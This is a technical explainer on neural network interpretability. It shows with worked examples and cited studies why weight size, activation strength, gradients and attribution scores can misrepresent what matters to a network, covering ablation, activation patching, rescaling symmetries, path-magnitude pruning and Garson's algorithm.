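# Why weight size, activation strength and attribution scores can mislead about what matters to a neural network

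## What it means for an input or a part of a network to matter

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, and a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Much of the work is deciding which inputs and internal parts matter for some behaviour, such as which words of a prompt led to a refusal, or which of several hundred thousand internal units to study more closely. Researchers can look for large numbers, which is quick, or they can remove or change a part, run the network again and see what happens to the output, which is slower. The two methods can give different answers, partly because "matter" can refer to at least four different quantities.

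### A network small enough to write out

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one output, $y$:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad y=2h_1-h_2$$

The intermediate numbers $h_1$ and $h_2$ are *units* (many papers say "neurons"). Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In this example, the function replaces negative values with zero. The fixed multipliers are called *weights*. They are 1 and 1 for $h_1$, 1 and −1 for $h_2$, and 2 and −1 for the output. Units that the network computes in the same step form a *layer*. Large networks have many more layers and units, and they usually add a constant to each sum, but they use the same kind of arithmetic.

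The value of a unit on a particular input is its *activation*. On the input (3, 1), the activations are 4 and 2, and the output is 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. On the input (1, 3), with the same weights, the activation of $h_2$ is zero and the output is 8.

A *gradient* lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. At (3, 1) both units are above zero, so nearby the network is $y = 2(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = x_1+3x_2$, and the gradient is (1, 3). The 3 is a sum over the two paths from $x_2$ to the output, 1 × 2 through $h_1$ and (−1) × (−1) through $h_2$. At (1, 3), where $h_2$ is zero, the gradient is (2, 2). A gradient therefore describes the network only near one input. Training also uses gradients, but of the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Training shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

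### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Much later work has followed the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which an embedding table turns each token into its starting vector. Every layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*.

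An attention block consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. A head moves information from the residual stream at one token position to the stream at another. The MLP is a much wider version of the little network above and treats each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a final step converts them into probabilities for the next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation,

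$$\text{logits}=W_U\Big(e+\sum_h a_h+\sum_l m_l\Big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_h$ is what head $h$ added at that position and $m_l$ is what the MLP of layer $l$ added. Because the stream is a plain sum, every head and every MLP has its own term in every logit.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also work with *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that is meant to stand for one concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a long list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. The list's length is typically 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

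### Four senses of "it matters"

Let $f(x)$ be the output under study, such as one logit, and let $x_i$ be the value of an input or internal part $i$.

*Sensitivity* is how much the output moves when the part changes slightly:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

On the input (3, 1), the small network's sensitivity to $x_1$ is 1 and its sensitivity to $x_2$ is 3. By this measure, $x_2$ matters three times as much as $x_1$.

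*Contribution* is a share of the output. It needs a baseline input $\bar x$, often all zeros, and it divides the difference in output among the parts, so that the shares $R_i$ add up:

$$\sum_i R_i=f(x)-f(\bar x)$$

For a linear function, the obvious division is $R_i=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses it to show that contribution and sensitivity can differ greatly. Its example predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. An extra dollar in the second investment returns about ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. But someone who invests 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second ends up with 115,000, of which 105,000 comes from the first and 10,000 from the second. Sensitivities are useful for deciding where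 to invest the next dollar, while contributions explain where the final balance came from.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity and contribution have different units: sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. Its example is $\sin(x_1)+\cos(x_2)$ at the point (0, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0), so the output is sensitive only to $x_1$. But the output is 1, all of it from the cosine term, so only $x_2$ contributes relative to a baseline of $x_1=0$, $x_2=\pi/2$, where the function is zero.

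An *attribution score* is a number that assigns part of a network's output to an input or internal component without removing that input or component. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into an amount for each input, and distinguishes it from the effect of an intervention. For a nonlinear function, many different splits add up correctly, and attribution methods differ in which one they produce.

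*Necessity* concerns what happens without the part. The experimenter forces it to some replacement value $\tilde x_i$, which the notation of causal inference writes as $\text{do}(x_i=\tilde x_i)$, and runs the network again:

$$\text{necessity}_i=f(x)-f\big(x\mid \text{do}(x_i=\tilde x_i)\big)$$

In the small network, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 6 to 2, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it from 6 to 3. The drops of 4 and 3 add up to 7, which is more than the whole output, so unlike contributions, they do not divide the output into shares. Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever $y$ is above 2.5. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the answer to "no", but setting $x_2$ to zero does not. Only $x_1$ is therefore necessary for the answer, even though the gradient for $x_2$ is three times as large.

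For a task with many prompts, accuracy can take the place of $f$. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, allow for the fact that removing any sizeable piece of a network does some damage. They compare the chosen set of parts with a random set of the same size and make-up:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set}-\text{accuracy without the chosen set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

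*Usefulness* is the loss that the part saves, on average over data with correct answers $t$:

$$\text{usefulness}_i=\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(x\mid\text{do}(x_i=\tilde x_i)),\,t\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x),\,t)\big]$$

A part can change the output a lot and still be useless or harmful. Setting $h_2$ to zero on the input (3, 1) raises the output from 6 to 8. This increases the squared error from 0 to 4 if the correct answer is 6, but reduces it from 4 to 0 if the correct answer is 8. The unit is useful in the first case and harmful in the second, even though removing it changes the output by 2 in both.

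Loss can be measured against the correct answers or against the intact model's own predictions. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the model's predictions and mentions the correct labels as a common alternative. Measured against the model's own prediction, the loss from removing $h_2$ is 4 whatever the correct answer is, so it shows that the model's behaviour changed but not whether it got worse. Attribution methods can also use loss. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method called SAGE, which divides the reduction in expected loss among the inputs instead of dividing a single prediction.

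*Functional importance* covers both necessity and usefulness: it is the change in output, or in loss, when someone removes or changes the part.

### Mattering to the network and mattering in the world

All four quantities describe a network, not what causes or predicts the outcome outside it. An input's role in the network can differ from its relation to the outcome when inputs carry the same information. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a minimal case in which two inputs always have equal values and the outcome equals that value. A network that computes $f=x_2$ doesn't use $x_1$, although $x_1$ predicts the outcome perfectly. A network that computes $f=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ makes the same predictions on all real data but does use $x_1$, since its output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0). Even so, $x_1$ adds no information about the outcome once $x_2$ is known.

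Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same split on health records in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. They computed Shapley values, which credit each input with the average effect of adding it, taken over all orders in which the inputs could be added. The version that breaks the statistical dependence between inputs gave body mass index no credit. The version that preserves this dependence gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with waist circumference and other inputs that the model used.

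The right version depends on the job. Chen and colleagues found that, for applicants whom a bank's model had turned down, the version that cut the ties between inputs was much better at identifying which inputs to change to lower the predicted risk. In a search among 1,000 genes for the 40 that determined a simulated drug response, the version that kept the ties recovered more of the 40. Someone who inspects a network's internals is nearly always in the loan applicant's position, because they are studying one particular model. Audits can be an exception. A model can depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates even though the developers excluded the attribute itself, and the version that keeps the ties can help reveal this by giving credit to the unused input.

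### Ablation, patching, direct effect and total effect

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a weight, after which the experimenter runs the network again. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a part of the network. The network still needs a value in that part's place, so the experimenter substitutes one. Three substitutes are common. *Zero ablation* sets the part's activation to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a collection of inputs. *Resample ablation* sets it to its value on another input, drawn at random from the collection.

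The choice of ablation method changes the result even in the small network. On the inputs (1, 1), (3, 1) and (5, 1), the unit $h_2$ has activations 0, 2 and 4, which average 2. On the middle input, the output is 6. Zero ablation of $h_2$ raises it to 8, mean ablation leaves it at 6 because $h_2$ already has its average value there, and resample ablation with the value from (5, 1) lowers it to 4. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that zero is an arbitrary point, while mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If all the inputs are English sentences, these two methods keep the part of the activation that marks the text as English. Each substitute also introduces its own errors.

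*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input, which the experimenter chooses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value. The experimenter checks how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change, and repeats this for every part of interest. The choice of prompt for the first run determines what the experiment can find. Using the Louvre prompt isolates the parts that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would isolate the parts that handle the language.

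Patching works in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that they are not symmetric. Putting activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour. Putting activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. If the output needs both A and B, replacing either one breaks the behaviour in the first test, but restoring only one in the second test doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but replacing only one doesn't break it.

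A change to an early part also changes every later part that takes it as input. The *total effect* includes all of those consequences. The *direct effect* includes only what passes along one named route, usually the straight path through the residual stream to the logits. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both for a part $z$ that an experimenter changes to $\tilde z$, with $m(x)$ for the original values of all the other parts:

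$$\text{total}=f\big(x\mid\text{do}(z=\tilde z)\big)-f(x)$$

$$\text{direct}=f\big(x\mid\text{do}(z=\tilde z,\;m=m(x))\big)-f(x)$$

Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit for "Rome", and a later MLP adds another 3 because of what the head wrote. Zero-ablating the head lowers the logit by 7, which is the head's total effect. If the MLP is held at its original output, the same ablation lowers the logit by only 4, which is the head's direct effect. Multiplying a part's output by the unembedding gives its direct effect on the logits without a second run, as long as the normalisation scale stays fixed. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. *Path patching* isolates routes between two internal parts by letting a patch reach only one chosen later part.

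The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from medicine and statistics. A drug, for example, may act on a disease directly and also through the aspirin that patients take for the headaches it causes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the distinction to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and this change is the total effect of the word. To find how much of the effect passes through a given unit, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the unit to the activation it has with "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the ratio when the word is changed to "man" but the unit is held at the activation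 it has with "nurse".

### Why people look at magnitudes at all

Testing every unit by intervention takes many runs. The models in Li and Subramani's study are small by current standards, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, but each has between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP units. Ablating those units one at a time on 1,000 prompts would take at least 229 million runs per model.

Magnitudes take very little computation. Anyone with the weights file can compute the size of every row of every matrix without data or running the model. Activations do require data, but only an ordinary run, without gradients or a separate run for each part. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a first-pass screen that reduces the number of candidates before tests that need more compute, and their survey includes cases where it produced useful results. Lai and colleagues (2024) ranked MLP units by their average activation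 on texts in different styles to find candidates to switch off when changing the model's style. Galichin and colleagues (2025) scored features by how often and how strongly they were active around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and found features associated with uncertainty and exploratory reasoning.

Weight size and activation strength should sometimes indicate what matters, because when a unit reaches the output only through a weighted sum, zero-ablating it removes exactly its weight times its activation. In the small network on the input (3, 1), $h_1$ has an output weight of 2 in absolute value and an activation of 4, so zero-ablating it moves the output by 8. For $h_2$ the values are 1 and 2, so zero-ablating it moves the output by 2. Some trained networks come close to this simple case as a whole. Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network that classified film reviews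 as positive or negative, and found it so nearly linear that every attribution score they tried agreed with the measured effect of deleting words, for almost any number of words deleted at once.

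## The same function can have large or small weights

The size of a weight depends on the unit of measurement of its input. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (Ko, Oehmcke and Gieseke, 2019) illustrates this with a linear model that has a weight of 10 on its first input and 0.1 on its second. Judging by weight size would suggest that the first input matters a hundred times as much. Suppose the second input is a distance in metres and someone converts it to kilometres. Each distance becomes 1,000 times smaller, so the weight has to become 1,000 times larger to give the same predictions. It goes from 0.1 to 100, which is larger than the weight on the first input.

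Contributions don't change with the input's unit, because they are in units of output. A distance of 5,000 metres adds 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 to the prediction, and a distance of 5 kilometres adds 100 × 5 = 500. Sensitivity does change with the unit, because in a linear model it is equal to the weight.

A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input over the data. The product is how much the output changes when the input changes by a typical amount. Ko and colleagues instead divide each weight by its uncertainty, estimated from how much the weight fluctuates during the last steps of training. In the simplest version of their score, the weight and its uncertainty have the same unit, so the unit cancels.

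### Rescaling a hidden unit

Anyone can look up whether a column of data is in metres or kilometres. The activations inside a network have no such label, and their scale is just as arbitrary. Take one hidden unit with incoming weights $u$, an outgoing weight $v$ and a bias $b$, which is the constant that the network adds to the unit's weighted sum. The unit adds $v\max(0,\,u\cdot x+b)$ to the output. The function $\max(0,z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number $\lambda$ doesn't change its sign, so $\max(0,\lambda z)=\lambda\max(0,z)$, and therefore

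$$\frac{v}{\lambda}\max(0,\;\lambda u\cdot x+\lambda b)=v\max(0,\;u\cdot x+b)$$

Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights $u$ and bias $b$ by a positive number $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weight $v$ by $\lambda$ leaves the network's output the same on every input. This *rescaling symmetry* also preserves the products $vu$ and $vb$. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) show in *Path-conditioned training* that these products and the sign of $v$ determine what the unit adds to the output. Each hidden unit has its own $\lambda$, so a network with a million hidden ReLU units has a million scales that can be changed independently without affecting any prediction.

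Whether weights can be rescaled without changing the function depends on the nonlinearity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), lists the same rescaling symmetry for close relatives of ReLU. A tanh network doesn't have it, because tanh levels off at 1 and −1 and only allows the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights to be flipped together.

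A network with two hidden units is enough to make weight size misleading:

$$f=100\cdot\text{ReLU}(0.01\,x_1)+1\cdot\text{ReLU}(0.5\,x_2)$$

For positive inputs this equals $x_1+0.5\,x_2$, so a change in $x_1$ has twice the effect of the same change in $x_2$. But $x_2$ looks more important in the first layer, where its weight of 0.5 is fifty times the 0.01 on $x_1$. *Magnitude pruning*, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, would delete the 0.01 first, which cuts $x_1$ out of the network. On the input (1, 1), the output would fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

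Now rescale each unit so that its two weights are equal. For the first unit, $\lambda=100$ turns 0.01 and 100 into 1 and 1. For the second, $\lambda=\sqrt2$ turns 0.5 and 1 into 0.707 and 0.707:

$$f=1\cdot\text{ReLU}(1\,x_1)+0.707\cdot\text{ReLU}(0.707\,x_2)$$

The function is the same, but the first-layer weights now correctly rank $x_1$ first. Deleting one of the smallest weights now removes $x_2$ and lowers the output only to 1. The weights still understate the difference between the inputs: their ratio is 1.41 instead of 2, because each balanced weight is the square root of the product of the unit's two original weights.

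The table below compares the two versions on the input (1, 1). The first number in each cell is for $x_1$ and its hidden unit, and the second is for $x_2$ and its hidden unit.

| Quantity | Original version | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weight | 0.01, 0.5 | 1, 0.707 |
| Output weight | 100, 1 | 1, 0.707 |
| Activation of the hidden unit | 0.01, 0.5 | 1, 0.707 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the first-layer weight | 100, 1 | 1, 0.707 |
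| First-layer weight times its gradient | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| Product of the weights from input to output | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| Drop in output when the hidden unit is set to zero | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |

Weights, activations and gradients with respect to weights all depend on the scale. The weight of 0.01 has a gradient of 100 because it is so small that adding another 0.01 would double it. Multiplying a weight by $\lambda$ divides its gradient by $\lambda$, so the weight times its gradient stays the same. The product of the weights along a path from input to output also stays the same, because $\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$ cancel. Rescaling changes which weights look small, but it doesn't change the effect of deleting a given weight or a whole unit, because zero stays zero when rescaled.

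Rescaling hidden units also leaves the gradients with respect to the network's inputs unchanged, since they depend only on the function the network computes. It therefore can't change the scores from an attribution method that uses only those gradients, although measuring the inputs in different units still can.

### The same freedom in transformers

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists several pairs of matrices in transformers that can be rescaled in this way. Each attention head has two such pairs. The first is the query and key matrices. A head compares a query vector from the position that receives information with a key vector from each position that could supply it, by taking their dot product, $q\cdot k$. Multiplying the query matrix by $c$ and dividing the key matrix by $c$ leaves every attention score unchanged, because $(cq)\cdot(k/c)=q\cdot k$. The second pair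 is the value and output matrices. The head applies them one after the other, so a factor of $c$ in the value matrix cancels against $1/c$ in the output matrix.

Many recent language models use an MLP called SwiGLU:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big]$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because the path through $W_{\text{up}}$ has no nonlinear function, multiplying a unit's weights in $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c$ and dividing its weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$ leaves the output unchanged, as long as the gate matrix stays the same.

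Older models such as GPT-2 use a function called GELU, whose output isn't proportional to its input. GELU(1) is 0.84, but GELU(2) is 1.95 rather than 1.68. The MLP weights in those models therefore can't be rescaled this way without changing what the model computes, although their attention matrices can.

Attention weights can be mixed as well as rescaled. Zhao and colleagues note that transforming the queries by any invertible matrix leaves the head's function unchanged if a matching inverse transforms the keys. For example, rotating the head's internal coordinates can turn the weights (1, 0) into (0.707, 0.707), splitting one large weight into two medium ones. Some methods of encoding word order rule out most of these mixtures for queries and keys but still allow rescaling. Every version has the same product of query and key matrices and the same product of value and output matrices. Elhage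 and colleagues used these two products, rather than the four separate matrices, to describe what a head does.

### Pruning a rescaled image classifier

If path products survive rescaling, they could replace weight size as a measure of importance. A network has far too many paths to list, though. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number at about $10^{53}$ for ResNet-18, an image classifier with roughly 12 million weights. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, get around this by computing only a sum for each weight. The *path-magnitude* of weight $\theta_i$ is the total of the absolute path products over all paths $p$ that go through it:

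$$\text{PathMag}_i=\sum_{p\,\ni\, i}\;\prod_{j\in p}|\theta_j|$$

In the small network, both weights on $x_1$'s path have a path-magnitude of 1, and both weights on $x_2$'s path have 0.5. Gonon and colleagues compute the path-magnitude of every weight in a large network by replacing the weights with their absolute values, running the network once, taking the gradient of the result with respect to each weight and multiplying it by that weight. For ResNet-18 this took 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 for reading off the weight sizes.

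They also prove that deleting a set of weights changes the output by at most the sum of their path-magnitudes, multiplied by the largest absolute input value or by 1, whichever is larger. The real change can be much smaller, because the bound adds the sizes of paths that would cancel and counts paths through units that are inactive on the input. Their theory covers ReLU networks with pooling and skip connections, but not attention.

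To test the score, Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, then rescaled pairs of consecutive layers. For each channel, the counterpart of a unit in this type of network, they drew a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 at random. They multiplied the channel's incoming weights by the factor, divided its outgoing weights by it, and adjusted the normalisation layer in between so that the function stayed the same. They then deleted a fixed share of the weights, chosen by either magnitude or path-magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in the original training run, and retrained the network. Because of this reset, the rescaling could affect the final accuracy only by changing which weights were deleted.

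The table gives the percentage of test images that the retrained networks classified correctly. The network without any pruning scored 67.7%.

| Share of weights deleted | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By magnitude, original network | 69.0 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| By magnitude, rescaled network | 68.8 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 15.8 |
| By path-magnitude, either network | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |

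Rescaling made little difference when a small share of the weights was deleted, but at 80% magnitude pruning did about 51 percentage points worse. Path-magnitude pruning selected the same weights in the original and rescaled networks. On the original network, however, magnitude pruning did slightly better than path-magnitude at every level, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The experiment shows that weight size can fail badly after a rescaling that no test of the model's predictions could detect, but it gives no reason to abandon weight size in a network that nobody has rescaled.

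### Rankings by the gradients of the weights

Some methods judge a part of a network by the gradient of the loss with respect to the part's weights. As in the small network, these gradients depend on the scale of the weights. If one matrix in a pair is multiplied by $c$ and its partner is divided by $c$, the gradient of the first is divided by $c$ and the gradient of its partner is multiplied by $c$.

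Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how much this matters in trained models. Kim rescaled each attention head in a model by a different factor and checked that the model's predictions did not change. Kim then ranked the heads by the norm (overall length) of their gradients and compared this ranking with the original model's. The main tests covered 66 combinations of a layer and a matrix pair in four types of text classifier (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). The factors ranged from 0.125 to 10.

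Rescaling changed none of the predictions, but in the median test only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. Two other scores kept the same top three in all 66 tests. One was the measured change in the logits when Kim removed a head's output. The other multiplied the norm of each block of weights by the norm of its gradient, so the scale cancelled.

Kim also used gradient rankings to prune whole models, deleting the 22 lowest-ranked of 144 heads. The largest discrepancy came from an ELECTRA model that classified sentence sentiment with 95.18% accuracy. The rankings from the original and rescaled versions disagreed about four of the 22 heads. Deleting the heads ranked lowest in the original version, which kept the scale produced by training, reduced accuracy to 50.92%, close to guessing, while deleting those ranked lowest in the rescaled version reduced it only to 94.84%.

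Rescaling can in fact produce any ranking at all. Let $a$ and $b$ be the squared gradient norms of the two matrices in a head. After rescaling by $c$, the head's combined score $S$ is given by

$$S^2=a\,c^2+\frac{b}{c^2}$$

This score has a minimum of $2\sqrt{ab}$ and no maximum. One can rank the heads in any desired order by picking increasing target scores above every head's minimum and solving for each head's $c$. Kim used this method to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in one DistilBERT layer. The factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53, and no prediction changed.

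These results are about raw gradient norms. Many pruning methods multiply each weight by its gradient, which removes the dependence on scale. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates the rise in loss from deleting a weight $\theta_i$ as $\tfrac12 h_{ii}\theta_i^2$, where $h_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Gonon and colleagues prove that rescaling also leaves this score unchanged, because $h_{ii}$ falls by a factor of $\lambda^2$ when $\theta_i^2$ rises by the same factor. But computing second derivatives for millions of weights takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut estimates them from one random draw. This estimate includes terms from other weights, which scale differently and cancel only when averaged over many draws. In their experiments, the estimated scores changed with rescaling.

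### How training chooses the scale

An obvious reply is that training doesn't pick these scales at random. No ordinary training run multiplies a channel's weights by 4,096 and divides the next layer's by the same number. Developers also commonly train with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$. Rescaling keeps the product $ab$ fixed, and

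$$a^2+b^2=(|a|-|b|)^2+2|ab|$$

The last term is constant, so the penalty is smallest when $|a|=|b|$. In the small network, the sum of squared weights is about 10,001 for the original version and 3 for the balanced one. The two versions make the same predictions and therefore have the same loss on the data, so the penalty selects the balanced version, whose first-layer weights are also in the right order. By the same argument, the penalty for a unit with many incoming and outgoing weights is smallest when the two sets of weights have equal norms.

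Even without a penalty, plain gradient descent tends to preserve balance. Suppose the loss depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their product, and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that product. With very small training steps, $a$ changes at the rate $-gb$ and $b$ at the rate $-ga$, so $a^2-b^2$ changes at the rate $-2gab+2gab=0$. Weights that start small and balanced therefore stay balanced. The AdamW optimiser, a common choice for training transformers, rescales its steps, so it doesn't follow this rule exactly.

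Measurements support the reply, at least for attention. In the gradient study, Kim compared the norms of paired matrices in eight public text and image classifiers. The larger norm typically exceeded the smaller by about 2% for query and key matrices (at most 19%) and by 9% for value and output matrices (at most 43%). Balancing every head would take factors between 0.837 and 1.077, a much narrower range than the 0.5 to 2 used in Kim's mildest rescalings. In 324 tests on DistilBERT, an average of 79% of the top three heads stayed in the top three after these mild rescalings, compared with 51% for factors from 0.125 to 10. Unequal scales within attention pairs are therefore probably a minor source of error in an unedited classifier of this kind. Kim's survey of norms didn't cover MLP units or models that generate text.

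Balance doesn't make single weights fully comparable, however. Consider

$$f=5\cdot\text{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2)+3.5\cdot\text{ReLU}(3.5\,x_3)$$

Both units are balanced, since the norm of (3, 4) is 5. The weight on $x_3$ is 3.5, larger than the weight of 3 on $x_1$. But on the input (1, 1, 1), deleting the weight on $x_1$ lowers the output by 15, compared with 12.25 for the weight on $x_3$. Even after each unit is balanced, a weight's effect depends on the weights that follow it, which can differ between units.

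The L2 penalty also does not correct for the units of the inputs. An input has no incoming weights to balance against its outgoing ones, so its scale comes from the data. In the distance example, the weight adds 0.01 to the sum of squares if the data are in metres and 10,000 if they are in kilometres. The penalty would shrink the weight far more with kilometres, although distance is equally informative in either unit.

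Layers that feed into normalisation are another exception. Zhao and colleagues point out that batch normalisation, which divides a unit's values by their standard deviation over a batch of examples, cancels any positive factor in the unit's incoming weights. The outgoing weights don't have to shrink to compensate when the incoming weights grow, so the penalty doesn't balance the two.

Finally, the weights in a published model may not have the scale that training produced. Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory, and Kim notes that some methods first even out the weight ranges of adjacent layers or move scale from the activations into the weights. These steps preserve the function but change the sizes of the weights and their gradients. Anyone comparing weights in a compressed model should therefore find out how the developers processed it, or balance the pairs first.

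Such edits can also affect later training. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim rescaled the matrix pairs of a partly trained language model with 123.8 million parameters and then resumed training. The edit hardly changed the loss at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 points higher than without it. The optimizer, AdamW, moves both matrices of a pair by about the same absolute amount, which is too little for the enlarged matrix and too much for the shrunken one. Periodically rebalancing the pairs during the resumed training brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the unedited run.

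## Large contributions that cancel

Multiplying the weights along a path gives a number that rescaling can't change. But an input usually reaches the output by several paths, and some of the products can be positive while others are negative. In the following network they cancel exactly:

$$h_1=2x+z,\qquad h_2=3x,\qquad y=3h_1-2h_2$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $y=6x+3z-6x=3z$. The input $x$ has the two largest weights in the first layer but has no effect on the output.

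The hidden units do affect the output. On the input $x=z=1$, both activations are 3 and the output is 3. Zero-ablating $h_1$ lowers the output to −6, and zero-ablating $h_2$ raises it to 9. Although $h_2$ contains only $x$, without it the network could not subtract the $x$ that comes in through $h_1$.

### Adding up weights with and without their signs

Researchers in ecology, chemistry and medicine often rank the inputs of small networks by their weights. A common method is Garson's algorithm, from 1991. It works out what share of each hidden unit's incoming weight belongs to each input, ignoring signs. It then multiplies the share by the size of the unit's outgoing weight and adds up the results over all hidden units:

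$$G_i=\sum_j\frac{|w_{ji}|}{\sum_k|w_{jk}|}\;|v_j|$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output. In the small network:

| Hidden unit | Share of $x$ | Share of $z$ | Size of outgoing weight | Score for $x$ | Score for $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 1 |

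Dividing by the overall total of 5 gives $x$ 80% of the importance and $z$ 20%, although only $z$ affects the output. Path-magnitude has the same weakness because it also adds absolute values. The paths from $x$ total 12, and the path from $z$ totals 3.

Garson's percentages also change with rescaling. Rescaling $h_2$ by $\lambda=10$ lowers the share of $x$ to 69%, and rescaling it by 0.1 raises the share to 96%. According to *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, a documentation page for the R package NeuralNetTools, the score doesn't show the direction of an input's effect, and the algorithm works only for networks with one hidden layer and leaves out any direct connections from input to output.

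The connection-weight method keeps the signs:

$$C_i=\sum_j w_{ji}\,v_j$$

The connection weights method gives $x$ a score of 2 × 3 + 3 × (−2) = 0 and $z$ a score of 1 × 3 + 0 × (−2) = 3, which are the coefficients in $y=3z$. The method is exact here because the hidden units are linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out that the contributions can be read directly from the coefficients in this case. The method also extends to several hidden layers, but NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* advises against comparing its values between models.

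With ReLU on the hidden units, the signed method fails as well:

$$y=3\,\text{ReLU}(2x+z)-2\,\text{ReLU}(3x)$$

The weights are the same as before, so $x$ still gets a score of 0. That score is correct when both hidden units are active. But at $z=-2$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to −6. Over that range $2x+z$ never rises above zero, so $h_1$ stays at zero and nothing offsets $h_2$. The two paths cancel only on inputs that activate both units, and the weights alone don't show which inputs do.

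The signed method can even miss the main effect in a network:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)+0.5\,\text{ReLU}(z)$$

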